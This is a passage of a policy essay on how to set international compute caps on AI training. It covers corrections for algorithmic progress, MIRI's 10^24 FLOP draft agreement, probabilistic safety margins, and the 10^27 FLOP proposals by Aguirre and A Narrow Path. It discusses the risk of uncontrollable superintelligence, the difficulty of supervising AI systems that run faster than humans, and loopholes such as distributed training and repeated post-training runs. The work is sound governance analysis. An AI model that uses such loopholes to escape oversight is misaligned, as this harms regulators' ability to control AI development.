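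Barnett's hypothetical caps limit everything a researcher computes in a given period. The running example limits only single training runs and leaves out most failed experiments. It would therefore slow research much less, unless governments also restricted work on algorithms, as some advocates propose. DeepSeek-V3 is a real case of progress with limited hardware. DeepSeek trained it under US export controls in 2.8 million chip-hours, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

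AI systems that do research could push g in the other direction. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an assessment by METR, which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance.

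METR's estimate doesn't translate directly into g because METR measured performance on tasks rather than savings in compute. If efficiency did improve twice as fast, each year would bring two years' worth of gains. That would square g, so a yearly gain of 3 would become 9, and 6 would become 36. One such year before the cap took effect would lower the two figures in the running example to about 10^23 and 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

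Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* considers a more extreme case, in which AI fully automates its own development. It argues that such systems could create far more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power, although limits on experiments and the time needed for training would slow this. A cap adjusted once a year could not keep up with such rapid progress.

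### Post-training and inference

A g based on pretraining loss leaves out any improvements developers make after pretraining. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improves efficiency by a further factor of 3 a year. Multiplied by the pretraining gain of 3, this gives 9, close to Anson Ho's best guess.

Some of these gains come in jumps. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models then cost much more to run. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A regulator who judged the two by training compute alone would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 as the more capable model.

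*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models, and attributes about a factor of 3 to better algorithms. That factor applies to the cost of using a model, so it does not belong in the formula for training compute. However, the owner of a finished model can buy about three times as much reasoning each year as the year before for the same money, and lowering the cap on new training does not prevent this.

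For the running example, a g of 3 is too low because it leaves out post-training. It is also well below the yearly gain of about 13 implied by DeepSeek-V2, which approximately matched GPT-4 after 14 months with a twentieth of the compute. But 13 is probably too high for a legal developer under the cap, who would have to count large teacher models toward it and could not use methods that work only at scale. A g of 6 is a reasonable central value, which makes 2 × 10^22 FLOP the better estimate and 3 × 10^23 a generous upper limit. The true figure could still be several times lower than 2 × 10^22.

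### Rules for lowering the cap

The simplest rule is to keep the cap fixed. Developers can then plan years ahead, and nobody has to agree on g again. But the capability the cap permits keeps rising as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold each year, then after two years a cap of 2 × 10^22 FLOP would allow a model that would have taken about 7 × 10^26 FLOP to train with the methods behind GPT-4.

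Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for a falling ceiling in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay published in 2023. Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down all large computing clusters, limit the compute anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower the limit over the following years to compensate for more efficient algorithms. The passage gives no starting figure or rate. The correction formula can supply a schedule:

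| Start of year | Cap if g = 3 | Cap if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 2028 | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 2029 | 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 6.1 × 10^20 FLOP |
| 2030 | 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^20 FLOP |

These schedules correspond to reductions of about 9% and 14% a month. A falling cap also makes enforcement harder each year, because inspectors have to watch ever smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024.

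A schedule set in law lowers the cap without further negotiation, which protects it from lobbying and deadlock. But if the law assumes that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and they actually become 6 times as efficient, the cap becomes too loose by another factor of two every year. Progress may also be uneven, since Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of design. A cap that falls at a steady rate would be too strict during the quiet periods and fall too slowly after a breakthrough.

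An expert body could respond to such changes, as in davidad's proposal for a board that can vote to lower the cap quickly. It would need better evidence than outsiders have now. Davidson wants companies to train models with their new methods at the previous year's scale and publish the results. A regulator could require the same test at the scale of the cap, which would show directly how much of g remains in small runs. The test should measure progress towards a fixed capability, such as GPT-4's scores, because the measured rate of progress can depend heavily on the choice of comparison. In one projection by Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

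The board could use benchmark data to decide when to meet. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a doubling in the speed of progress became detectable within two or three months. But their detection method raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without any acceleration, so an alarm would justify an investigation but not an automatic cut.

Alternatively, the law could tie the cap to measured capability. Whenever a developer trained a model under the cap that beat GPT-4, the cap would drop below the compute used to train it. This rule needs no estimate of g, but it takes effect only after the forbidden capability exists. It also gives developers a reason to hide good results, since revealing them would lower the cap. It would work best as a backstop to a schedule of cuts, with an expert body free to cut faster.

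### Reasons to raise it

The least controversial reason to raise a cap is that it turned out to be stricter than its purpose required. If scale dependence slowed progress under the cap, a schedule based on a sixfold gain would soon forbid models weaker than GPT-4. Tests at the scale of the cap could reveal this, and raising the cap would then bring it back in line with its purpose.

Better safety methods are another reason to revise the cap. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits on laboratories. They would cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. A compute cap could rise in the same way, one step for each milestone. Defining the milestones is difficult, because a developer might meet one on paper without making its models any safer.

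Some people object to holding capability down at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits in medicine and science, and that developers can build it safely, though they should slow down. This is an argument against a lasting cap at GPT-4's level, whatever the exact number. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, a company that such a cap would bind.

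Even someone who accepts these reasons has grounds to make raising a cap harder than lowering it, because a model trained after a mistaken increase continues to exist. The first larger runs would also produce more capable models than one would expect from their compute, because developers would have improved their methods while the cap was low. A law could let the expert body lower the cap by a simple majority but require a supermajority to raise it.

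## Setting the cap below today's models as a safety margin

A cap set at the best estimate of the dangerous amount of compute has about an even chance of being too high. A regulator can reduce that chance by dividing the estimate by a safety margin. Some advocates want a margin so large that the cap falls below the training compute of models already in use.

Proponents of a cap below today's models argue that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, and that if a developer trained one that people could not control, there might be no second chance. Governments can raise a cap that proves too low. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* (2025) compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where "the correct decision is to slam on the brakes".

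The cliff comparison supports having a margin but doesn't determine its size, since a driver can stop anywhere short of the edge. It also applies only to irreversible harms. If the feared model would only help fraudsters until its developer switched it off, a regulator could set the cap near the best estimate of where the danger begins and lower it after the first bad case.

### The MIRI agreement

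MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* applies this reasoning in a draft agreement that would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Further training of a model that predates the agreement would count as post-training, so its owner could use at most a tenth of the compute allowed for training a new model.

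A developer who plans a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist. During the run, the agreement's technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities look worrying. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

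The agreement also requires anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, an unmonitored cluster of that size would reach the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would take two years to reach the cap of 10^24. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't find clusters this small reliably.

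The counting rule uses the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. Large automated searches count as training if they update a model's parameters.

People may keep using every model that already exists, including those above the cap. MIRI estimated that between 50 and 100 models were above it in mid-2025. Many have public weights, and MIRI reasons that governments cannot stop people from running them but can stop large modifications. The post-training limit applies to each run separately, so ten successive runs of 10^23 FLOP would each comply. Inspectors would have to notice the pattern and refuse approval.

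The United States and China would initially make up the Executive Council, which governs the agreement, and each would have a veto. The head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Either country could therefore block an extension of an emergency cut. A lasting cut would need the same agreement as an increase, which is a weakness in a cap meant to err on the side of caution.

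### MIRI's reasons for 10^24

MIRI starts from the aim of giving the world the most advanced AI it can have without substantially increasing catastrophic risk. On its own, this aim might support a cap above the models of 2025, because MIRI did not consider them dangerous in that way.

MIRI's next reason for a lower cap is that it does not think scaling laws can show how much compute a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher would need. It therefore admits that its cap would be "a gamble". It bets that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. It also bets that secret research after that date will not make 10^22 FLOP enough to train one, since nobody would monitor runs below that level.

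MIRI then points out that current models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices with biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI had announced that it wanted a "true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". Automated research particularly worries MIRI because inspectors will find it much harder to verify any limit on AI research once many people can automate it. MIRI ends its main reasons with the fog comparison, which it uses to argue that this uncertainty favors a low cap.

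MIRI also considered secondary, practical matters. It expected one or two years to pass before an agreement took effect, during which better methods would make a run of 10^24 FLOP more productive. Large runs are easier to detect than small ones, which favours a higher cap, but MIRI gave this little weight. It put the monitored threshold at 10^22 FLOP so that hobbyists and people doing other kinds of computing would not cross it by accident. MIRI would accept models somewhat better than today's if it knew where the danger began, so its aim is not a freeze. It recommends staying below the frontier only because it does not know.

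None of these reasons singles out 10^24 FLOP over, say, 3 × 10^23 or 5 × 10^24. MIRI says it is not tied to the figure and expects negotiators to revisit it. It looks like a round number a little below the training compute of some well-known models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). A training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars.

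The margin below those models is small. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match R1 within the cap after 15 months. It would take 9 months with a sixfold yearly gain, and less than 6 with the 20-fold gain that MIRI later came to expect. By the time the agreement took effect, a legal training run could probably produce a model at least as good as the ones MIRI chose to stay below.

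### Restricting research on algorithms

MIRI proposes restricting the research that causes this erosion. Its agreement describes three dangers of continued research. First, ordinary progress would eventually make consumer computers dangerous. Second, sudden advances could come too fast for inspectors to keep up. MIRI cites an estimate that the Transformer design alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Third, a different approach to AI might need so little compute that no cap on training could contain it.

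Epoch AI describes how, if progress is rapid, novices could afford to train models that help them make biological weapons soon after the leading models gain that ability. How soon depends on the rate of progress, but lowering the cap would not help much if it had to fall to the amount of compute one person can buy.

The draft covers research on training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce" the compute it needs, on methods for training across scattered or unmonitored chips, and on better AI chips. An office within the technical body would classify this research as either controlled, meaning researchers may pursue it under supervision, or banned. Research for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

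The wording misses much of ordinary progress, which consists largely of modest improvements that rarely reduce compute dramatically on their own. The whitelist partly closes this gap, because a developer who legally found a new technique could not use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body approved it. However, inspectors would not see the code for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

To verify the restrictions, governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. MIRI thinks this is feasible because the relevant group is small. It counts 2,708 listed contributors across six leading models and estimates that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. It acknowledges that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary hardware would be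 much harder to find.

The agreement cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. Under that law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. MIRI notes that American courts have never settled whether this rule is constitutional, which weakens the precedent. Molecular biologists adopted a voluntary restriction at the 1975 Asilomar conference, where they agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

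MIRI wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer through their own work. That assumption now looks weaker, because METR has since tentatively attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI. If people are allowed to keep using all existing models, they can use them to look for better algorithms. A ban on such research that is enforced by tracking human researchers would miss much of this work unless inspectors also monitored what the models were doing. MIRI considers that kind of monitoring more invasive and possibly less reliable than monitoring training.

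### Earlier drafts with the same cap

Miotti (2023) proposed 10^24 FLOP before MIRI did, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. The paper sets a "Moratorium Threshold" at that level and a "Danger Threshold" at 10^21 FLOP. Developers training models between the two would have to follow safeguards such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. Even GPT-2, which took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train, would exceed the lower threshold.

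Miotti's treaty is harsher on existing models than MIRI's. It would require governments to prohibit possessing and using systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, as well as developing them. Training Falcon-180B, whose developer had released the weights two months earlier, took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the law counted operations at every precision, anyone who had downloaded the model would have had to delete it.

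The treaty does not restrict algorithm research, but it acknowledges that dangerous systems will need less compute over time and requires governments to review the cap at least once a year. An international agency could lift the cap if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Miotti calls the thresholds imperfect proxies and does not derive them from any estimate of danger.

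The second draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for a worldwide halt. The draft already has all four of MIRI's numbers and describes them as guesses. A footnote says that the limit of 16 H100-equivalents is twice the level that the book calls clearly safe.

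| | Miotti, 2023 | Book's draft, 2025 | MIRI's agreement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on new training | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Separate cap on post-training | None | 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Oversight begins at | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Largest unmonitored cluster | No figure | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Who controls the thresholds | Member states, later an agency | 15-member council, by majority | US and China, each with a veto |
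| Algorithm research | Unrestricted | Broad restrictions | Narrower restrictions and a whitelist |

MIRI mainly changed who decides and how. The book's draft creates an agency modelled on United Nations bodies, with a council that includes the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members. If the agency does not respond to a proposed training run within 30 days, the developer can go ahead unless the agency extends the deadline. Under MIRI's agreement, a run cannot go ahead until the inspectors explicitly approve it.

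The book's draft also restricts any change to the methods behind frontier models that makes them more capable or efficient, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. MIRI narrowed this to research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification. The narrower rule spares many harmless projects, but the cap then depends more on officials recognizing early which ideas matter. The cap stayed at 10^24 FLOP in all three drafts, even though they span two years of rapid progress.

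### Calculating a margin

A regulator can choose a margin more systematically by stating how uncertain the danger point is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that experts put the dangerous amount of compute at about 10^26 FLOP, and that their uncertainty about its exponent follows a normal distribution with a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of 1.5. They then think there is about a two-thirds chance that the true figure lies between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^27. The chance that a cap is too high is

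P = Φ((log10(cap) − 26)/1.5)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. For a cap of 10^24, the value is −1.33 and the chance is about 9%. For 10^25 it is about 25%. To reduce the chance to 1%, the regulator has to go 2.33 standard deviations below the mean:

log10(cap) = 26 − 2.33 × 1.5 ≈ 22.5

This gives a cap of about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about 3,000 times below the central estimate of 10^26 FLOP. The cap depends heavily on the standard deviation, even when the central estimate stays the same.

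| Standard deviation | Chance that 10^24 is too high | Chance that 10^25 is too high | Cap with a 1% chance of being too high | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 200 |
| 1.5 | 9% | 25% | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3,000 |
| 2 | 16% | 31% | 2 × 10^21 FLOP | 45,000 |
| 3 | 25% | 37% | 10^19 FLOP | 10 million |

A single H100 could reach the cap in the last row in about six hours. A training cap that low is unusable, so a regulator who is this uncertain has to control something else, such as research or the chips themselves.

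Real estimates can easily be this uncertain. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a 2023 model of AI progress, reports a distribution in which automating all human jobs takes between ten and a billion times as much compute as automating a fifth of them. If that is a 90% range, the standard deviation is about 2.4. The distribution describes a gap between two levels of AI, so it is only a rough guide to uncertainty about the danger point, but around a mean of 26 it would give a 1% cap of about 2 × 10^20 FLOP.

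A high central estimate offers little reassurance if the uncertainty around it is wide. Barnett and Besiroglu's method for estimating the training compute for transformative AI gave a median of about 10^35 FLOP, but the spread was so wide that a normal distribution fitted to it would still put about 5% of the probability below 10^24 FLOP.

Running the calculation backwards shows what someone who proposes a cap must believe. With a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, someone who chooses 10^24 FLOP and accepts only a 1% risk that this is too high must think the danger point is most likely around 3 × 10^27 FLOP. MIRI calls a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. If it held the invented distribution and expected any superintelligence to be fatal, it should be troubled by a 9% chance that its cap was too high. It could reply that the chance of catastrophe is lower than 9%, because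 someone would also have to find the right method and get the run past the inspectors.

The invented distribution leaves out the important evidence that by 2025 developers had trained models such as Grok 3 with more than 10^26 FLOP, and no catastrophe had followed. If 10^26 FLOP was safe with the methods of 2025, then 10^24 FLOP should remain safe until methods are 100 times as efficient. That would take about four years if efficiency tripled each year, two and a half years if it rose sixfold, and a year and a half if it rose 20-fold. I think MIRI's margin is best understood as the time before legal training runs go beyond what developers have already tried. The restrictions on research matter so much because they could extend that time to decades.

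The record of existing models is not complete protection, though, since people may still find dangerous ways to use them.

### A tenfold margin in the running example

Correcting for better algorithms gave a central figure of 2 × 10^22 FLOP for the 2027 cap at GPT-4's level. A tenfold margin lowers that to 2 × 10^21, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-2. One H100 could do that much computation in about seven weeks. The same margin lowers the generous upper figure from 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^22.

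Excluding the most extreme estimate, plausible rates of progress imply that matching GPT-4 would take between 5 × 10^20 and 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If that is a 90% range, the standard deviation is about 0.84 orders of magnitude, and a tenfold margin leaves about a 12% chance that someone could beat GPT-4 within the cap. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a roughly 90-fold margin and a cap near 2 × 10^20 FLOP. The regulator should apply the margin to the central estimate, because applying it to one based on a deliberately pessimistic rate of progress would count the same uncertainty twice.

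The resulting cap is 500 times stricter than MIRI's, and MIRI wouldn't even monitor training runs of that size, although it is trying to prevent a much worse outcome. MIRI's cap can be higher because MIRI would tolerate models well beyond GPT-4 and tries to stop algorithms from improving, while the example cap has to hold capability at a 2023 level after nearly four years of algorithmic improvement.

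A tenfold margin is probably the most the example can justify. Because models better than GPT-4 are already public, slightly exceeding GPT-4's level would do nothing irreversible. The fog argument is therefore weak here, and a 12% chance of failure may be acceptable.

### Objections to a large margin

It is fair to call the margin arbitrary, because MIRI did not calculate 10^24 FLOP from a stated probability, and someone who assumed a slightly different standard deviation could defend a cap a hundred times lower. But leaving out the margin is also a choice about risk, since a cap at the central estimate has a 50% chance of being too high. If a regulator states the distribution and the acceptable risk, others can at least see where they disagree.

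MIRI also points to arms control, where negotiators have often settled on round numbers because a clear figure prevents disputes over vaguer wording. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits so far below existing fleets that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. These examples show that countries will accept low and somewhat arbitrary limits. They are less helpful for choosing the level of a compute cap, because admirals knew what a battleship of a given size could do, while AI developers are less sure what a model trained with a given amount of compute will be able to do.

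A more serious objection is that a low cap prevents people from training useful models. MIRI accepts that its agreement would give up beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It replies that people would keep the models they have, chip factories would stay open, and the technical body could exempt safe projects such as medical systems and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP. These exemptions would help with narrow systems but would do little for a scientist who needs a better general-purpose model.

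Some of the losses are also permanent, such as the deaths of patients whom a better model might have helped to treat in time. An advocate of a large margin can answer that extinction would be worse than these losses. That answer is strong if the chance of extinction is several per cent but weak if it is one in a million, so the case for a large margin depends on an estimate of the risk as well as on how uncertain we are.

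A low cap might also hinder safety research, because some researchers want to use more capable AI systems to help make later systems safe. MIRI replies that early systems of this kind may be unable to solve the hardest problems, and that more capable ones could be untrustworthy. It considers this plan possible but too risky to rely on.

The last objection is that the cap would be unfair. Companies that trained large models before the agreement could keep selling them, while a newcomer could not legally train a competitor. Governments might see the same inequality between countries. MIRI expects the United States to complain too, since the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". In 2025, MIRI estimated that lead at about six months over the nearest Chinese company.

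The Non-Proliferation Treaty created a similar inequality by letting the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons while other members promised not to build any. It has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea acquired them after leaving. MIRI hopes to avoid such exceptions by giving members supervised access to AI chips and denying the chips to everyone else. Models with public weights reduce the incumbents' advantage, since anyone can run them.

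Exempting existing models also gives developers who see a cap coming a reason to train the largest models they can before it takes effect. Miotti's ban on possession and use would remove that incentive, but governments would then have to find and delete copies of models that people have already downloaded.

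## Setting the cap above today's models and limiting speed as well

Two well-known proposals avoid the dispute over existing models by setting the cap above all models that existed at the time. Both cap training runs at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. They also limit speed, measured in FLOP/s, and rely on licences, liability and other rules to control dangerous models below the cap.

### Two proposals with the same cap

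Andrea Miotti and colleagues published *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, in 2024 and revised it in 2025. Its first phase is meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Later phases would build stable international institutions and then a science of powerful AI under human control. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, below existing models, and the new plan moved it above them.

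Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on training compute. The only reason it gives for this number, in a footnote to the chapter *How to not build AGI*, is that it was above the training compute of any AI system that existed then. Aguirre adds that a higher or lower number might be justified once people better understand how capability grows with compute.

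An earlier version of the essay, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023), came closer to deriving a cap. It argued for stopping near GPT-4's level because nobody knew how much further AI could advance before people lost control of it. It did not settle on limits but gave 10^25 FLOP and 10^16 FLOP/s as examples. The 2025 figures are 100 and 10,000 times as high, respectively.

Aguirre wants the cap to prevent runaway superintelligence, but concedes that a compute limit, "unless it is quite low", is unlikely to prevent AI that could badly disrupt civilisation. Liability and safety rules would have to deal with such AI. Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, but thinks it needs more political will because it would put all frontier development under a single international body.

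| | *A Narrow Path* | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Training forbidden above | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Speed forbidden above | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| What the speed limit covers | Probably training and running | Running only |
| Oversight of training from | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^25 FLOP (registration) |
| Oversight of hardware from | 10^17 FLOP/s (licence) | 10^18 FLOP/s (remote permission) |

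The figures for *A Narrow Path* come from the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU*, which also describes Aguirre's rule at 10^25 as licensing. But Aguirre's own text only requires developers to register such runs and report their compute. Whether they need approval depends on what the model can do.

### Limiting how fast a model runs

Aguirre's speed limit applies to the rate of compute during inference, which is the compute used to produce a model's next output divided by the time since its last output. For a model that runs steadily, this is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on. Networks that work together count as one system, but copies that answer unrelated customers would presumably count separately, so a popular chatbot would not break the limit just by having many users.

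A training cap does not limit how fast a system runs. Aguirre worries that people cannot supervise a system that works much faster than they do, and compares the supervisor to a chief executive whose staff all work a hundred times as fast as the executive.

The 2023 essay estimated the computing speed GPT-4 would need to keep pace with human thought. It took a figure of 560 trillion operations per token from a leaked account and assumed about seven tokens a second, which gives a few times 10^15 FLOP/s. But the leaked figure is a thousand times too high. A model that uses 280 billion parameters for each token needs two operations per parameter, or 560 billion per token. At seven tokens a second, about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s would be enough.

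At 10^20 FLOP/s, the same model could in theory produce about 180 million tokens a second, roughly what 25 million people would produce if each thought at seven tokens a second. Real systems would produce fewer, but even a tenth of that would be far more than anyone could follow. The 2025 limit therefore restricts how many AI agents can work together but doesn't keep them at a human pace.

Aguirre would enforce the limits through the chips. Each chip could hold a list of the other chips it may exchange data with, which would cap the size of a cluster. A chip could also perform a set number of operations and then stop until a remote "governor" renewed its permission. Any tightly linked cluster above 10^18 FLOP/s, about a thousand H100s, would need such permission regularly, including for training. However, Aguirre sets no maximum speed for training, so a developer with a million H100s at 50%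 utilisation could reach the cap in 23 days.

### Limiting how fast a model is trained

The scope of the 10^19 limit in *A Narrow Path* is less clear. *How to Catch a GPU* lists it as a limit on processing speed without naming the activity it restricts. A later policy brief from ControlAI applies the lower figure, 10^17 FLOP/s, to data centres and cloud providers. If the 10^19 limit also applies to data centres, it restricts both training and running models, since the same chips can do either.

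When a speed limit covers training, the most compute a developer can use is the speed limit multiplied by the length of the run. At 10^20 FLOP/s, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. At 10^19 FLOP/s, it takes 3.2 years. The table shows the largest legal run for different lengths of training, and the brackets show which limit binds. The first column is hypothetical for Aguirre's plan, because its speed limit does not cover training.

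| Length of run | Largest run at 10^20 FLOP/s | Largest run at 10^19 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP (speed) | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP (speed) |
| 116 days | 10^27 FLOP (both) | 10^26 FLOP (speed) |
| 1 year | 10^27 FLOP (cap) | 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP (speed) |
| 3.2 years | 10^27 FLOP (cap) | 10^27 FLOP (both) |

For runs smaller than 10^27 FLOP, the speed limit only sets a minimum duration. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take at least 12 days under the higher speed limit and 116 days under the lower one. These figures count operations that the chips actually perform. If the law limited the chips' theoretical speed, a developer with 50% utilisation would need twice as long.

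Few developers would spend three years training one model, because their methods would be out of date long before they finished. A limit of 10^19 FLOP/s would hold one-year runs to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so developers would rarely reach the cap of 10^27. The limit would also affect hardware that developers already use. The 25,000 A100s that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4 have a theoretical speed of 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, just under the limit, but 25,000 H100s have 2.5 times the speed allowed. If the limit does cover training, *A Narrow Path* leaves much less room for larger training runs than its cap suggests.

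A speed limit on training gives governments time to react, because a developer who decides to break the cap on total compute would need months or years to do so. Inspectors can also check a speed limit more easily than a cap on the total, because they can count the chips in a building without knowing what those chips have computed since they were installed.

The weak point of a speed cap is training spread across several sites. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10^20 FLOP/s, but as a reporting threshold for single data centres with fast internal networks. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, points out that methods such as Google's DiPaCo divide training among distant machines and might let developers train frontier models without triggering rules about clusters. Ten data centres at 10^19 FLOP/s each could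 together complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 116 days if the links between them did not slow the work. The cap would have to apply to the combined speed of all the sites working on one model.

### The case for headroom

The most obvious advantage of a high cap is that companies can keep selling their products and training ordinary successors to them. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre expects AI to remain an enormous industry under his proposed caps, because smaller models would still need large amounts of hardware. Companies could spend money on making models more reliable and specialised, or on combining several models into systems whose parts people can inspect. Aguirre notes that training AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

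These arguments are sound, but Aguirre first made them for a limit near GPT-4's level. If a cap of 10^25 FLOP would leave a large and useful industry, then preserving such an industry is not a reason to choose 10^27 instead.

A better reason to set the cap above today's models is that governments may sign a treaty with this cap more readily than one with MIRI's. Nobody has to withdraw a model, and the cap affects only the few companies that can afford such large runs. A top consumer graphics card of 2023, at 330 trillion operations a second, would need almost 100,000 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Signatories would then set up the institutions and chip controls before anyone had much to lose. But those who accepted the cap because they gave up nothing may resist when the agency wants to lower it.

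A higher cap would also make violations easier to detect. Breaking a cap of 10^27 FLOP takes 100,000 H100s about 234 days, whereas 1,000 H100s can break a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 23 days. Inspectors are much more likely to find the larger site.

### What a cap of 10^27 would stop

The cap looked more restrictive when people expected progress to come mainly from larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* forecast that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. A developer on that path would reach the cap well before 2030, and the cap would block the remaining 200-fold increase.

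Since then, developers have gained more from better methods than that forecast might suggest. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is under a tenth of a 10^27 FLOP cap. The cap would probably have allowed the larger ones too, since even Nesov's hypothetical 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 is less than a third of it.

So the cap would not have stopped any frontier model whose compute is known to be below 10^26, and it would do little to restrain a laboratory that improves mainly through better data, reinforcement learning and AI-assisted research. It would stop a developer from combining today's methods with ten or more times the compute of those Claude models. That has some value, because such a run might produce a much more capable system than any that exists now, but the cap would leave other ways to reach such a system open.

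The headroom also grows every year if the cap stays fixed. Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, and warns that a limit "would not be a useful one for very long" if general AI improved as quickly. At that rate, the cap would become about a hundred times looser in five years, or in about two and a half years if efficiency improved sixfold a year.

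The twenty years that *A Narrow Path* aims for is far too long to keep a cap fixed. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^27 FLOP at the end of that period would achieve as much as a run of 3.5 × 10^36 FLOP at the start. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could show that larger models were safe. The agency would probably need to start lowering the cap soon after the agreement took effect.

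A cap of 10^27 is far too high for the running example, because it is 50,000 times the central estimate of the compute a developer would need to match GPT-4 in January 2027. This isn't a flaw in either proposal, since both are meant to prevent superintelligence and would allow models far beyond GPT-4.

### Whether licensing can carry the load

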